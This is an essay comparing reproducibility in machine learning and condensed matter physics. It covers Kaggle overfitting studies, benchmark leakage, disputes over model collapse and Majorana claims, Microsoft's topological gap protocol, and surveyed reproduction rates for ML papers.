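*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looks for overfitting without building new test sets. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, secretly divides each test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set and immediately see their score on the public part, so they can keep adjusting their models to raise that score. The private part decides the winner, and its scores stay hidden until the competition ends. If entrants have overfitted, their public scores will be better than their private ones.

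Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting across 120 competitions. They focused on the 34 that scored entries by plain accuracy, and in all but one of them the public and private scores tracked each other closely. Even among the top tenth of entries in the most popular competitions, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point. A stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but it was small.

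One exception was a competition whose organisers had not split the data at random. Another had only 90 public test examples. A third had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so the test set was effectively much smaller.

Kaggle results may still make the wider field look more reliable than it is. Entrants know that hidden data will decide who wins, so they have a reason not to tune their models to the public score, while most researchers who publish papers face no such test.

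The evidence for language models is thinner, because recent studies have tended to reword old questions instead of writing new ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports tests of 34 models on paraphrased benchmark questions. Their scores changed enough to suggest that benchmarks overstate what the models can do, but their ranking stayed largely the same. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models answered school science questions less accurately after paraphrasing. Both results resemble the one from ImageNet, but rewording is a weaker check, because a model that has memorised an answer may still produce it when the question is reworded.

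Public test questions can also leak into a language model's training data. *Position: AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025), by staff at Kaggle, proposes treating test data as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model. It argues that when researchers must choose, they should prefer tests that resist leakage to tests that others can reproduce. This is a problem for Donoho's recipe, which requires a public dataset.

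Recht has also narrowed his claims for benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave, he still endorses Donoho's account and credits competitions with the rise of neural networks and the success of the protein-folding program AlphaFold. But he thinks that no leaderboard can settle what generative AI is worth, and that customers will decide this when they choose what to pay for.

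### What reuse leaves unchecked

People who reuse a method find out whether it works, but usually not whether the explanation for why it works is right. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from research that compares artificial networks with brains. A paper in Nature and two at NeurIPS claimed that networks trained to keep track of their own position naturally develop activity patterns like those in mammals' brains. Rylan Schaeffer and others later argued that the patterns came from the researchers' design choices, not from the task. Anyone who reran the original code would have seen the patterns whichever explanation was right.

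Reuse can even spread a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a formula for how far a language model's output shifts when the model writes several answers and keeps the best one. Other researchers built studies on it, but the formula gives only an upper limit on the shift. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to check how the error affected those studies. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) mentions a widely used benchmark for learning from graphs (networks of linked items) that contained wrong values, which affected six years of research. The formula and the benchmark were both popular, so these cases count heavily against the idea that popular work gets corrected quickly.

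Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, is a more ambiguous case. The paper that introduced it has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Researchers may have kept using the method because it was useful to them, but in that case its popularity is not evidence that the published results were right.

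Most papers probably never face this test. Donoho acknowledges that a researcher can share everything and still attract nobody's interest. Suppose 1,000 papers each propose a method, and people adopt the 20 that work best. The field's tools will be sound even if half of the other 980 papers are wrong. A specialist may know which papers to ignore, but a doctor or student who comes across one does not. Donoho and Recht make a good case for trusting the tools, but not for trusting the literature.

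Closed models are another gap, as Recht himself complains. A researcher who sends prompts to a company's model can't inspect or retrain it. Even when a company releases the trained model, outsiders often don't know what text it learned from, which limits what they can conclude. In *standard error of what now* (2025), Recht blames corporate influence for NeurIPS not requiring code. Millions of people can still find out whether a closed model is useful to them, but they can't check a paper's claim about how its makers made it useful.

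### Two disputes and a proposal

When somebody does find a mistake, there is no regular place to publish the finding. Journals can correct or retract a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the big machine-learning conferences, which publish most of the important work, generally have no editorial board to do this after acceptance and leave withdrawal to the authors. Critics turn to blogs and social media instead. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned baseline, but he reported it only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

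In June 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Referees would judge critiques by separate standards, the criticised authors could respond, and each accepted critique would link to the original paper. Donoho co-wrote the proposal, so he evidently doesn't think frictionless sharing is enough by itself.

One of their examples is *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation*, by Aaron Defazio and Konstantin Mishchenko, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the ICML conference in 2023. It deals with the learning rate, the size of the steps in which a program adjusts its internal numbers during training. For simple, bowl-shaped problems, theory gives a good fixed step size:

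step = D / (G√n)

Here D is the distance from the starting point to the solution, G is the steepest slope, and n is the number of steps. But nobody knows D in advance, and a guess that is ten times too large or too small makes the guaranteed error about five times worse. Defazio and Mishchenko presented an algorithm that estimates D as it runs, and proved that the algorithm converges on the solution.

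Francesco Orabona, who also works on methods that need no such tuning, objected that the core of this was eight years old and that similar algorithms already had stronger guarantees. If he is right, the paper added nothing new. Schaeffer and colleagues, who include Orabona, present only his side. Reuse can't settle the argument, because an algorithm runs equally well whoever thought of it first. The proposed track might not settle it either, since its draft rules would exclude a critique that only disputes credit, though Orabona's point about stronger guarantees would have a better chance.

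The dispute over "model collapse" matters more for what people believe about AI. As AI-written text fills the internet, future models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. A 2024 paper in Nature by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, along with several well-cited conference papers, promoted the view that models trained this way would quickly deteriorate. Critics, including Schaeffer, Kazdan and Donoho, replied that the experiments trained each new model only on the output of the one before. They compared this to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 only on GPT-4's answers. When they mixed real and generated data, they found little or no decline.

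A toy example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the "model" is an estimate of average height from 100 real people. It generates 100 invented heights scattered around its estimate, and the next model estimates the average from those. If each model uses only the latest batch, every generation adds a random error of the same size, so after ten generations the expected squared error is ten times the original. If each model instead uses all the data so far, real and invented, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The expected squared error after ten generations is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, times the original, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original, however many generations follow.

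Both calculations are correct, and anyone can reproduce them. The dispute is over which one better resembles how companies will really train their models. The critics' assumption seems closer, because a developer has little reason to delete good old data, but they are a party to the dispute and their account of it is one-sided. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute the original experiments. They object that the sweeping forecast in those papers rests on an unrealistic premise, a problem that open code does not prevent.

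Critics make mistakes too. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a refutation whose authors found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. But open code helps critics. To show what the new track might publish, Schaeffer and colleagues released a critique of a prominent 2025 conference paper, using the paper's own code to argue that its evidence didn't support its main claim.

### What conferences have done since

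Since 2018 the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which the computer scientist Joelle Pineau started, has invited researchers to repeat published work. *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge would become an official track of the December 2026 NeurIPS conference in Sydney, and that failures to reproduce a result would be as welcome as successes. Authors must first get their paper into the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

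The track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment, keeps its papers out of the conference proceedings, and requires reproducibility to be their central focus. The track covers only claims published since 2025, which rules out critiques of D-Adaptation and the original model-collapse papers. Some specialist conferences have similar schemes. ECIR, a conference on search technology, asked for reproducibility studies in its 2026 *Call for Reproducibility Papers* and did not require the reproductions to succeed.

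Other schemes check the code. Since 2017 some conferences and journals of the Association for Computing Machinery have awarded badges to papers. Some badges mean only that the code is available or usable, while others mean that an independent team has obtained the results, with or without the authors' code. A committee usually does the checking before publication, and only if the authors volunteer. The journal *IEEE Access* introduced badges in 2025, some showing that a paper's code is available and others that the journal's staff have confirmed the code runs and gives the stated output.

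López-Moreno and colleagues want journals and conference proceedings to let anyone submit checks of published papers. A paper could earn one badge for a successful reproduction and another for a successful replication. Referees would review failed checks as well, and the journal would attach confirmed failures to the original paper. The proposal is still untested, and its authors suggest starting with a six-month trial on five to ten papers.

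López-Moreno and colleagues want publishers to keep these records because volunteers and companies may not. Papers with Code, a website that had linked papers to their code and collected benchmark results since 2018, disappeared in mid-2025 after years under Facebook's ownership, and some of its records can't be recovered. López-Moreno and colleagues concede that their badges would not have exposed the wrong values in the graph-learning benchmark, because every team that checked the code would have used the same faulty data.

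## The case that physics has a replication problem of its own

Some condensed matter physicists think their field has a replication problem too. Their field has by far the largest division of the American Physical Society, with nearly 6,700 members, though people who hold machine learning to the standard of physics usually have particle physics in mind. In May 2024 a group of these researchers met for three days at the University of Pittsburgh with journal editors, research funders, journalists and lawyers. Akrap, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) set out the group's conclusions in *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics*, which the journal *Physical Review B* published in 2026. They write that they "share a concern that a growing replication crisis exists" in their field.

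Akrap and colleagues argue that funders seldom pay for physics experiments to be repeated and journals seldom publish the repeats. They are answering a common argument among physicists that a false result will fail as soon as somebody repeats the experiment, because the laws of nature are the same everywhere. When a line of research dies out, outsiders can't tell whether physicists stopped believing its central claim or moved on to a newer topic.

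### Small teams and few samples

Most condensed matter studies come from teams of ten people or fewer, who often build their own apparatus and write their own software. Their samples are hard to copy, because two wires or crystals made by the same recipe can differ in small ways that change the result. If another laboratory can't reproduce a finding, the original group can say that the other laboratory had a worse sample, and may be right.

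Statistics help less in condensed matter physics than in particle physics. The five-sigma rule suits a detector that records enormous numbers of collisions, but a condensed matter paper may rest on a few devices that each show the effect differently. Akrap and colleagues say that statistical methods are often not feasible for such results, and that parts of the field are fairly qualitative in practice.

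Readers also see very little of the data. A paper's main conclusions typically rest on three to five figures, which the authors chose from months or years of measurements, and many authors share only the numbers behind those figures. Anyone can redraw the graphs from those numbers, so the result is reproducible in a narrow sense, but the conclusion may still fail on the measurements the authors left out. Journals' rules allow this. Nature asks for a "minimum dataset", which authors can interpret as they like, and the American Physical Society has told authors at some of its journals to explain where their data are without requiring them to share any.

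Striking claims bring jobs and grants in physics, as in other sciences. Akrap and colleagues describe another incentive, which is stronger in experimental work. A result can be more valuable when it is hard for others to obtain, so a group has a reason not to make it easy to repeat.

The National Academies report on reproducibility suggested that results from more controllable systems would replicate more often. Its example from physics was measuring a semiconductor's band gap (a range of energies that its electrons can't have) with a tunnelling microscope. According to Akrap and colleagues, physicists find this measurement difficult, and the result depends on how they analyse the data.

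### Four patterns that looked like discoveries

The best evidence for the Pittsburgh group's view comes from one of its organisers, the physicist Sergey Frolov, and concerns the search for new states of matter. Theory predicts that electrons in some very cold materials will act together as if they were a new kind of particle. The most sought-after of these are Majoranas, which should appear in pairs, one at each end of a thin superconducting wire (one that carries current without resistance). A quantum computer could store information across such a pair, where it should be well protected from noise.

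Physicists call a material that can host Majoranas "topological". They often can't observe this state directly, so they look for a "smoking gun", an electrical pattern that the state should produce, as predicted by theory. Frolov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *“Smoking gun” signatures of topological milestones in trivial materials*, obtained four such patterns from devices that were not in a topological state. The devices served as controls, so any exotic-looking pattern in them had to have an ordinary cause.

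The first pattern was a supercurrent (a current that flows without resistance) that grew in a magnetic field. Electrons in ordinary superconductors form pairs with opposite spins, and a strong field tends to break these pairs. In a rarer kind of superconductivity, which physicists are still trying to confirm, the spins line up and a field could help. Other groups had interpreted growing supercurrents as a sign of something exotic. In a nanowire of indium antimonide coated with tin, Frolov's group saw the supercurrent roughly double, from 0.5 to just over 1 billionth of an ampere, as the field rose to 0.6 tesla.

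The effect disappeared when the group changed the voltage on a nearby control electrode. It occurred only within a range of one or two hundredths of a volt, and in most of the samples the supercurrent was largest with no field. The likely cause was a resonance in the device that suppressed the current at low field and shifted away as the field increased.

The second pattern was a plateau in conductance, the ease with which current flows. A Majorana should give a conductance of exactly

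G = 2e²/h

where e is the charge of an electron and h is Planck's constant. This corresponds to a resistance of about 12,900 ohms, and it should stay the same while the experimenter varies the voltages. Frolov's group found such a plateau in a wire of indium arsenide and aluminium. But at other settings it found similar plateaus above 2e²/h, which the Majorana explanation doesn't allow. The more likely source was electrons trapped in accidental pockets near the end of the wire.

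The height of the plateau also depended on how much resistance the group chose to subtract for the rest of the circuit. It had to make this correction to get the conductance of the wire alone, and it put the figure at 15,795 ohms. For a wire exactly at the predicted value, subtracting 1,000 ohms more or less would change the result by 7 or 8%. An experimenter who knows which number to expect can easily settle on the correction that produces it.

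For the third pattern, the group shone microwaves on a junction between two superconductors. Under these conditions, the voltage rises in equal steps as the current increases. If Majoranas carried the current, every odd-numbered step should vanish. Over a range of microwave frequencies, the group found the first, third and fifth steps missing but not the second, fourth or sixth. However, there was almost no magnetic field, and Majoranas should not form in this device without one.

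The pattern did not hold in further measurements. At a lower frequency the second step also vanished, and at a different magnetic field the third and fifth steps came back while the second and fourth faded. The group's simulation showed that an ordinary bump in the junction's resistance can remove a step if the bump occurs at the right current. *Missing odd-order Shapiro steps do not uniquely indicate fractional Josephson effect* (Zhang, Mudi and colleagues, 2025), published in *SciPost Physics*, gives a longer account.

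The fourth pattern looked like evidence of fractional charge. Electrons enter a tiny island in a wire one at a time, and each one produces a stripe on a graph of the current. In the group's lead telluride wire, the stripes sometimes jumped sideways by about a third of their spacing, as though a third of an electron's charge had entered. Fractional charges do exist in flat layers in strong magnetic fields, but this was a wire with no field applied. Most likely, a whole electron had moved into a nearby trap and its electric force had shifted the stripes.

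After these four studies, a physicist who sees one of these patterns can no longer treat it as proof of a discovery. The studies don't prove that any earlier claim was false. They are not close replications, because Frolov's group often used different materials from the original experiments.

They also suggest how easily a false claim could arise without dishonesty. The four projects covered 169 devices and about 17,500 datasets, but the paper's main figures show only a handful of the datasets. If one dataset in a thousand looked convincing by chance, physicists could expect five or six in the 5,700 datasets behind the missing-steps study, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. The true odds are hard to calculate because the datasets aren't independent and physicists adjust the voltages until the expected pattern appears. Particle physicists correct for the number of places they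 looked, but a reader can't do that if the paper leaves out the number.

Frolov and colleagues therefore want authors to report how many devices they measured, describe the second-best sample as well as the best, and release all or most of their data. Vlad Pribiag, a co-author, compares a narrow result to a partial fingerprint, which could match many people. He says in the University of Minnesota's *Pribiag part of team tackling confirmation bias in condensed matter physics* that any good theory predicts what should happen when the settings change, so experimenters should check whether it does.

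The group had trouble getting this work published. Pittwire's *Physics isn’t immune to the replication crisis* (2026) reports that the group first sent some of the findings to the journals that had printed the original claims. Editors refused them because replications weren't novel, or because the original papers were several years old. Frolov then combined four experiments to make a larger point. The paper came out in Science on 8 January 2026, two years after the first submission. CNRS's *Sharing data to make science more reliable* gives its final title as *Data sharing helps avoid “smoking gun” claims of topological milestones*. Critics of machine-learning papers also complain that such work is hard to publish, though they can test a doubtful method without having to make a physical device such as a nanowire.

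### Two kinds of failure

Some prominent papers in the field have been retracted. In 2018, Microsoft-backed researchers reported in Nature that they had found Majoranas, based on a conductance plateau like the one in Frolov's second study. Frolov had seen nothing like it in his own similar experiments, so he asked for the data that the paper left out. According to Pittwire, he and others found that the team had selected unrepresentative data and manipulated some of it. The team retracted the paper in 2021 and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour". Nature has since published the retraction of a second Microsoft-backed paper. Microsoft told Stephen Nellis of Reuters in 2026 that the work for both papers took place outside its laboratories and that it had not reviewed the data before publication.

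Journals have also retracted papers on room-temperature superconductivity, which Akrap and colleagues list among the most severe cases. Known superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure. A practical one that worked in an ordinary room could carry electricity across a country without loss. Nature published claims of superconductivity near room temperature in 2020 and 2023 and later retracted both papers. In the field's most famous fraud, Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs invented data for a series of celebrated papers around 2000.

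A retraction tells readers how to treat a paper, but it can be hard to reach a verdict when nobody has cheated, as the dispute over a Copenhagen experiment shows. In 2020 a team led by Charlie Marcus reported in Science that nanowires with an aluminium shell gave signals consistent with Majoranas. Marcus also worked for Microsoft when the team first posted the work. Frolov and another physicist, Vincent Mourik, obtained more of the data and argued that it contradicted the paper. Science attached a warning in July 2021, and the University of Copenhagen later asked three outside physicists to investigate.

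The three examined data from 60 devices, four of which the paper had included. Scientific American's *Controversial Quantum-Computing Paper Gets a Hefty Correction* reports that they found no misconduct and thought the main conclusions survived. But they said the choice of data had led to "conclusions that did not adequately capture the variability of outcomes".

Much of the argument was about which voltages to include. The team had said the signals persisted throughout its chosen range, while Frolov and Mourik said the proper range was much wider and the signals filled only part of it. Marcus explained that before looking for Majoranas, his team had picked a narrow range to avoid noise. The outside physicists accepted this as physically sensible but said that including all the voltages would have given a more faithful picture.

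In 2025, five years after publication, Science lifted its warning and the authors added a 20-page correction. One of them, Saulius Vaitiekėnas, said it didn't really correct any errors. Frolov still wanted a retraction. No other group had replicated the result by then. Physicists in Austria had studied similar wires and found ordinary particles that resembled Majoranas, but Marcus objected that they had prepared the wires with a different chemical. He had offered his own wires to anyone who wanted to try, but nobody had accepted. A blind analysis might have prevented some of this dispute, because the team would have had to fix the range of voltages before it could see where the signals were.

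### Microsoft's automatic test

Microsoft tried something close to that. Its researchers designed the topological gap protocol, software that tests whether a wire is in the topological state, partly to keep anyone's hopes from influencing the answer. The first stage scans a wide range of voltages and magnetic fields for signals at both ends of the wire. The second stage, which takes about a day, measures the promising regions in detail to check whether the energy gap, the minimum energy needed to disturb the superconducting state, closes and reopens as the settings change. The software then passes or fails each region. Microsoft estimated from simulations that fewer than 8% of the passes would be wrong.

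Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, has argued since 2025 that the protocol is unreliable. Microsoft Quantum (2025) answered his first criticisms point by point in *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)*.

| Legg's objection | Microsoft's answer |
|---|---|
| The size of the measurement window can change the verdict | The windows differed for practical reasons, such as drift in the device, and small changes don't noticeably raise the rate of false passes |
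| The code treated simulated and real data differently | True of one setting, but correcting it produces only one false pass in about 700 regions |
| A loose definition counts 37% of conditions as topological | About 10% of all conditions qualify, and 37% is the share among those that survive the first stage |
| The raw data show disorder and no clear gap | The protocol finds a gap, and a separate kind of measurement doesn't fit a device without one |

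Microsoft also said it had shown its results were reproducible. It had made two measurements on one device and one on a second, which is very little by the standards of particle physics or machine learning.

Microsoft's second answer seems adequate, since one false pass in 700 is a small effect for a wrong setting to have. The first is weaker, because it addresses the average error rate, while Legg was also asking about the particular region Microsoft used. A more basic weakness is that the 8% figure holds only if real devices behave like the simulated ones, as Microsoft acknowledged when it published the estimate.

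The share of the protocol's passes that are wrong depends on how common topological regions are, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the protocol is applied to 1,000 simulated regions, of which 370 are topological, and that it passes half of the topological regions and 2% of the ordinary ones. It then passes 185 topological regions and about 13 ordinary ones, so about 6% of its passes are wrong. If only 10 of every 1,000 regions in real wires are topological, the same protocol would pass 5 of these and about 20 ordinary ones, and 80% of its passes would be wrong. If Majoranas never form in these wires, every pass is wrong. More simulations of the same kind can't show which case is closer to the truth.

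Nature published a fuller version of Legg's critique on 24 June 2026, together with a reply from Microsoft. The critique addresses a February 2025 Nature paper in which Microsoft had used the protocol to tune its devices. The University of St Andrews' *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft’s quantum computing claims* (2026) lists the main charges. Shifting the measurement window could change the result for the region that Microsoft had presented as a success, and the paper showed only the favourable results. Coding errors had caused Microsoft to miss other regions that the referees had asked it to check. The raw data, which the paper left out, looked disordered. Legg told Nellis that the search was like looking through a whole bakery's bread for the face of Jesus in a slice of toast.

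Microsoft stands by the paper, and Nature has not retracted it. In its reply, the company described the protocol as a "practical tuning tool" for finding good places on a chip. Chetan Nayak, who runs its quantum hardware effort, told Nellis that his team regularly uses the software to set up working chips, and that doubting it was like arguing about whether flight is possible while standing beside an aeroplane. In Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up*, he said that experts for DARPA, the US military's research agency, had evaluated public and private results and moved Microsoft into the last phase of a testing programme.

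Continued use doesn't prove that a method is sound, here or in machine learning, where defenders make the same argument. The software may well find settings at which a chip works, even if the chip works for some reason other than Majoranas. The judgment of DARPA's experts is better evidence, but outsiders can't examine the private results they saw. Many physicists had doubts before the critique came out. Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip* quotes one who credited the company with impressive strides but called its evidence for Majoranas "underwhelming to many".

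### How far these cases reach

Physicists investigated these papers because the claims were spectacular and the evidence seemed odd, so the papers can't show how often ordinary results fail. Most of the detailed cases also come from one small area, the search for Majoranas, where the signals are faint and the commercial stakes are high. A physicist measuring how well a new alloy conducts heat has less reason to hope for a particular answer.

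The same few critics also appear repeatedly. Frolov, Mourik and Legg all helped write the Pittsburgh report, so the report and the disputes are not independent signs of trouble. Frolov and Mourik also co-wrote a 2012 paper in Science that reported evidence for Majoranas, before other physicists found ordinary effects that could produce the same signals. That experience may make them better judges, but it doesn't make them neutral. Others have found problems too. The team that published the 2018 paper withdrew it, and the outside physicists in Copenhagen upheld the main conclusions but found that the chosen data did not show how much the outcomes varied.

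Supporters of the field can also argue that it corrects its errors. The 2018 paper stood for three years, Science put its warning on the Copenhagen paper the year after publishing it, and other physicists have disproved some prominent claims within weeks. Condensed matter physics has also produced lasers, integrated circuits and medical scanners, and Akrap and colleagues see no evidence that its progress has slowed. These technologies are a good reason to trust the findings that engineers have built on, but those findings are a small and unusual part of the literature. Correction also depended on somebody asking for unpublished data and getting it, and most papers never attract that much interest.

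No failure rate exists for physics as a whole. The closest thing in the Pittsburgh report is a survey in which 12% of junior members of the American Physical Society said they had witnessed a "less than truthful description of research techniques", and 7% said they had seen someone falsify data. These percentages can't be converted into a share of papers, because several people may have seen the same incident and one person may have seen many. Participants at the conference made their own guesses, which ranged from much lower to much higher than these figures.

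There is even less evidence that the problem is growing. Akrap and colleagues say that many physicists have noticed a shift towards flashier papers, but call this anecdotal. They also report that misconduct has not declined significantly over two decades, which suggests a lasting problem more than a worsening one.

Researchers have begun an organised replication effort in nanoscience, a neighbouring field that studies objects a few billionths of a metre across. *Nanoscience is latest discipline to embrace large-scale replication efforts* describes it as the first large one in the physical sciences. NanoBubbles, a European project co-led by the physicist Raphaël Lévy, is offering laboratories money and materials to spend a few months testing whether tiny fluorescent particles can act as sensors inside living cells. According to Briefly's summary of the same article, the target is a 2012 study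 that suggested carbon particles of this kind could detect copper ions. This might matter for medicine because high copper levels are linked to cancer and other diseases.

Several laboratories testing one claim can give a much firmer answer than a single critic. But Lévy says the aim is to resolve a controversy, and results that physicists already doubt will probably fail more often than average. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to choose papers at random, as the SCORE programme did in the social sciences. That would be slow and expensive in physics, where a single experiment can need custom-built apparatus.

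### Where the dividing line runs

In both a Majorana laboratory and a small machine-learning group, the same few people choose the settings, run the experiment, select the figures and hope for a positive result. Particle physicists divide these jobs among hundreds of colleagues and hide the answer until they have settled the analysis. Kaggle competitions also hide their test data, so in this respect they are more like a search at CERN than a condensed matter paper is.

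Openness also varies within each field. Frolov told Pittwire that many of his colleagues in astrophysics assume they should share their data, but in condensed matter he has had to argue for it. In machine learning, a company may publish a paper about a model that outsiders can't inspect. Machine-learning researchers can copy a program and a dataset exactly, which gives them one clear advantage over physicists who work with nanowires, since each wire is slightly different.

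Team size and working habits therefore probably affect reliability more than whether a paper is in physics or computer science. The evidence is circumstantial, since particle physicists also benefit from studying identical particles and having a theory that predicts what they should find. Large teams with careful habits can still go wrong, as the unexplained CDF measurement of the W boson's mass suggests.

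## How often machine-learning results repeat when others try

Machine-learning experiments are easy to repeat, but repeating them does not always give the published result. Several groups have tested this on samples of papers, with success rates from 12% to 100%. The rates vary this much mainly because the groups set themselves very different tasks.

### Getting the code to build

The easiest task is to obtain a program and build it, which means turning the authors' code into something a computer can run. In 2012 Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting wanted to show they could defeat a security method from a recent conference paper. The authors never sent their program, and their university asked for $2,263.66 to search for emails about it. In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg and Proebsting (2016) describe the larger study that followed. Their assistants looked for the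 code behind 601 papers on subjects such as databases, security and programming languages, and wrote to the authors if they couldn't find it.

Collberg, Proebsting and Warren obtained and built the code within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the papers, and for 48.3% with no time limit. The rate was 54.0% if they also counted code that its authors believed would build with reasonable effort. *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (2015), a longer report on the same study, gives the base for the 48.3% as the 402 papers whose results depended on code, though people sometimes quote the figure as a share of all 601 papers.

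The study's assistants didn't check whether any program gave the published results, and few of the papers were about machine learning. Some of their verdicts were also wrong. In Brown University's *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”*, volunteers rechecked some of the programs, apparently using an early version of the study's data. They built 34 programs that the assistants had marked as failures, and confirmed only two failures. The volunteers chose which programs to check, so these counts don't give the study's error rate, but they suggest that even building a program depends on who is trying.

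### One person and 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reports that he tried to reproduce 255 papers between 2012 and 2017. He wrote his own code without looking at the original programs, which is much harder than rerunning them. He counted a paper as a success if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large speed improvements he accepted the right order of magnitude, so a method reported to be 700 times faster could pass if he found it was 300 times faster. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

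Raff also emailed questions about 50 of the papers to their authors. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The 85% covers only 26 papers, so it can't be taken as the overall rate he would have reached with authors' help. He succeeded with 23 of the 50 papers he asked about (46%), compared with 139 of the other 205 (68%), presumably because he wrote to authors when he was stuck. The replies probably helped him, but authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that getting a reply may have made him try harder.

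Raff chose all the papers and did all the work himself, which could push the rate either way. He wanted most of the methods for a software library he was writing, so he began with common algorithms that other people had already rebuilt and that lecture notes explained. He also left out any paper whose code he had looked at before succeeding, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. Both choices favor a higher rate. On the other hand, he was not an expert in every topic. He failed with every paper on Bayesian methods or fairness and every paper that needed a cluster of computers, but a specialist might have succeeded with them.

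In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff calls his reproduction rate a lower bound, while Odd Erik Gundersen and his colleagues think it is probably too high. Both could be right, since Raff means what suitable experts could eventually reproduce and Gundersen's group is considering a broader range of papers. One of Raff's successful reproductions took him four and a half years, on and off. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, he proposed measuring how long a reproduction takes instead of marking each paper as a pass or a fail.

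Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. The best predictor of success was how many times he had to read a paper before he could write the program, and he reproduced every paper that he needed to read only once. Whether the authors had released their code made no significant difference, which is less surprising given that Raff didn't use it.

### Highly cited papers, with and without code

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, set out to reproduce the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware that they could not get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, without contacting the original authors. The team used the original code where they could find it and wrote their own if only the data were public.

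A paper was a full success if every experiment the team completed supported the original conclusion, and a partial success if at least one did.

| What the authors had shared | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The scoring in this test was lenient. One paper counted as a full success after the team had completed one of its ten experiments. Another counted as a partial success although seven of the eight completed experiments disagreed with the original. However, the time limit was harsh, and the team ran out of time on most of the papers with no result, including the disputed Doc2Vec paper.

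The samples are also tiny. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, who use the two rates to estimate reproducibility year by year, calculated 95% intervals with a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson devised for proportions. If a share p of n attempts succeeds, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 6 successes in 7 this gives 0.731 ± 0.244, or about 49% to 97%. For 5 in 15 it gives 0.367 ± 0.216, or about 15% to 58%. So when authors share code and data, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

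The results don't quite prove that sharing code helps, either. If sharing made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Sharing very probably does help, since running a program is easier than rewriting it, but part of the split may arise because careful authors are more willing to share.

These intervals account only for chance, not for the choice of famous papers, half of which had more than about 1,650 citations. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that this choice made their rates too high. Other small samples gave lower rates. Gundersen and colleagues mention a 2022 project that repeated only two of eight language-processing papers with open code and data. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* cites a 2019 study that reproduced 7 of 18 papers on neural networks that recommend products or films.

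Less famous papers often come without code. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, randomly sampled 101 of about 1,585 papers published between 2019 and 2023 on models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They read and scored the papers but didn't rerun anything. Only 19 papers linked to their code, 67 identified their data, and many of the links were broken. The median paper passed about half of 27 yes-or-no checks on whether a reader could find and reuse each part of the study.

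The audit found 427 problems, and only one paper had none. The total overstates how bad the papers were, because the auditors counted a paywall as a problem. But two papers contained phrases such as "novel insects" instead of "new bugs", a sign that somebody had disguised copied text. A random sample includes papers like these, which a list of the most cited papers usually leaves out.

### Reruns by AI agents

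In 2026 several teams used AI agents to try to repeat published results. These are programs that can write code, run it and fix their own mistakes over many steps. Using them makes large samples practical, but a failed attempt may be due to the agent's error rather than a problem with the paper.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, separated the two problems better than most. They began with 742 papers that the ICML 2026 conference had singled out as "spotlights". Of these, 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. The team drew 50 of them at random, then dropped 14 because of missing files, heavy computing needs or reliance on closed models. Five people, working separately with help from coding agents, tried to reproduce 1,463 results from the remaining 36 papers.

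The published score agreed with the new ones for 70.3% of the results and disagreed for 12.5%. The code for another 12.7% would not run because of missing files, software conflicts or bugs, and 4.4% needed too much computing or restricted access. Where the code ran, the scores agreed for 85% of the results.

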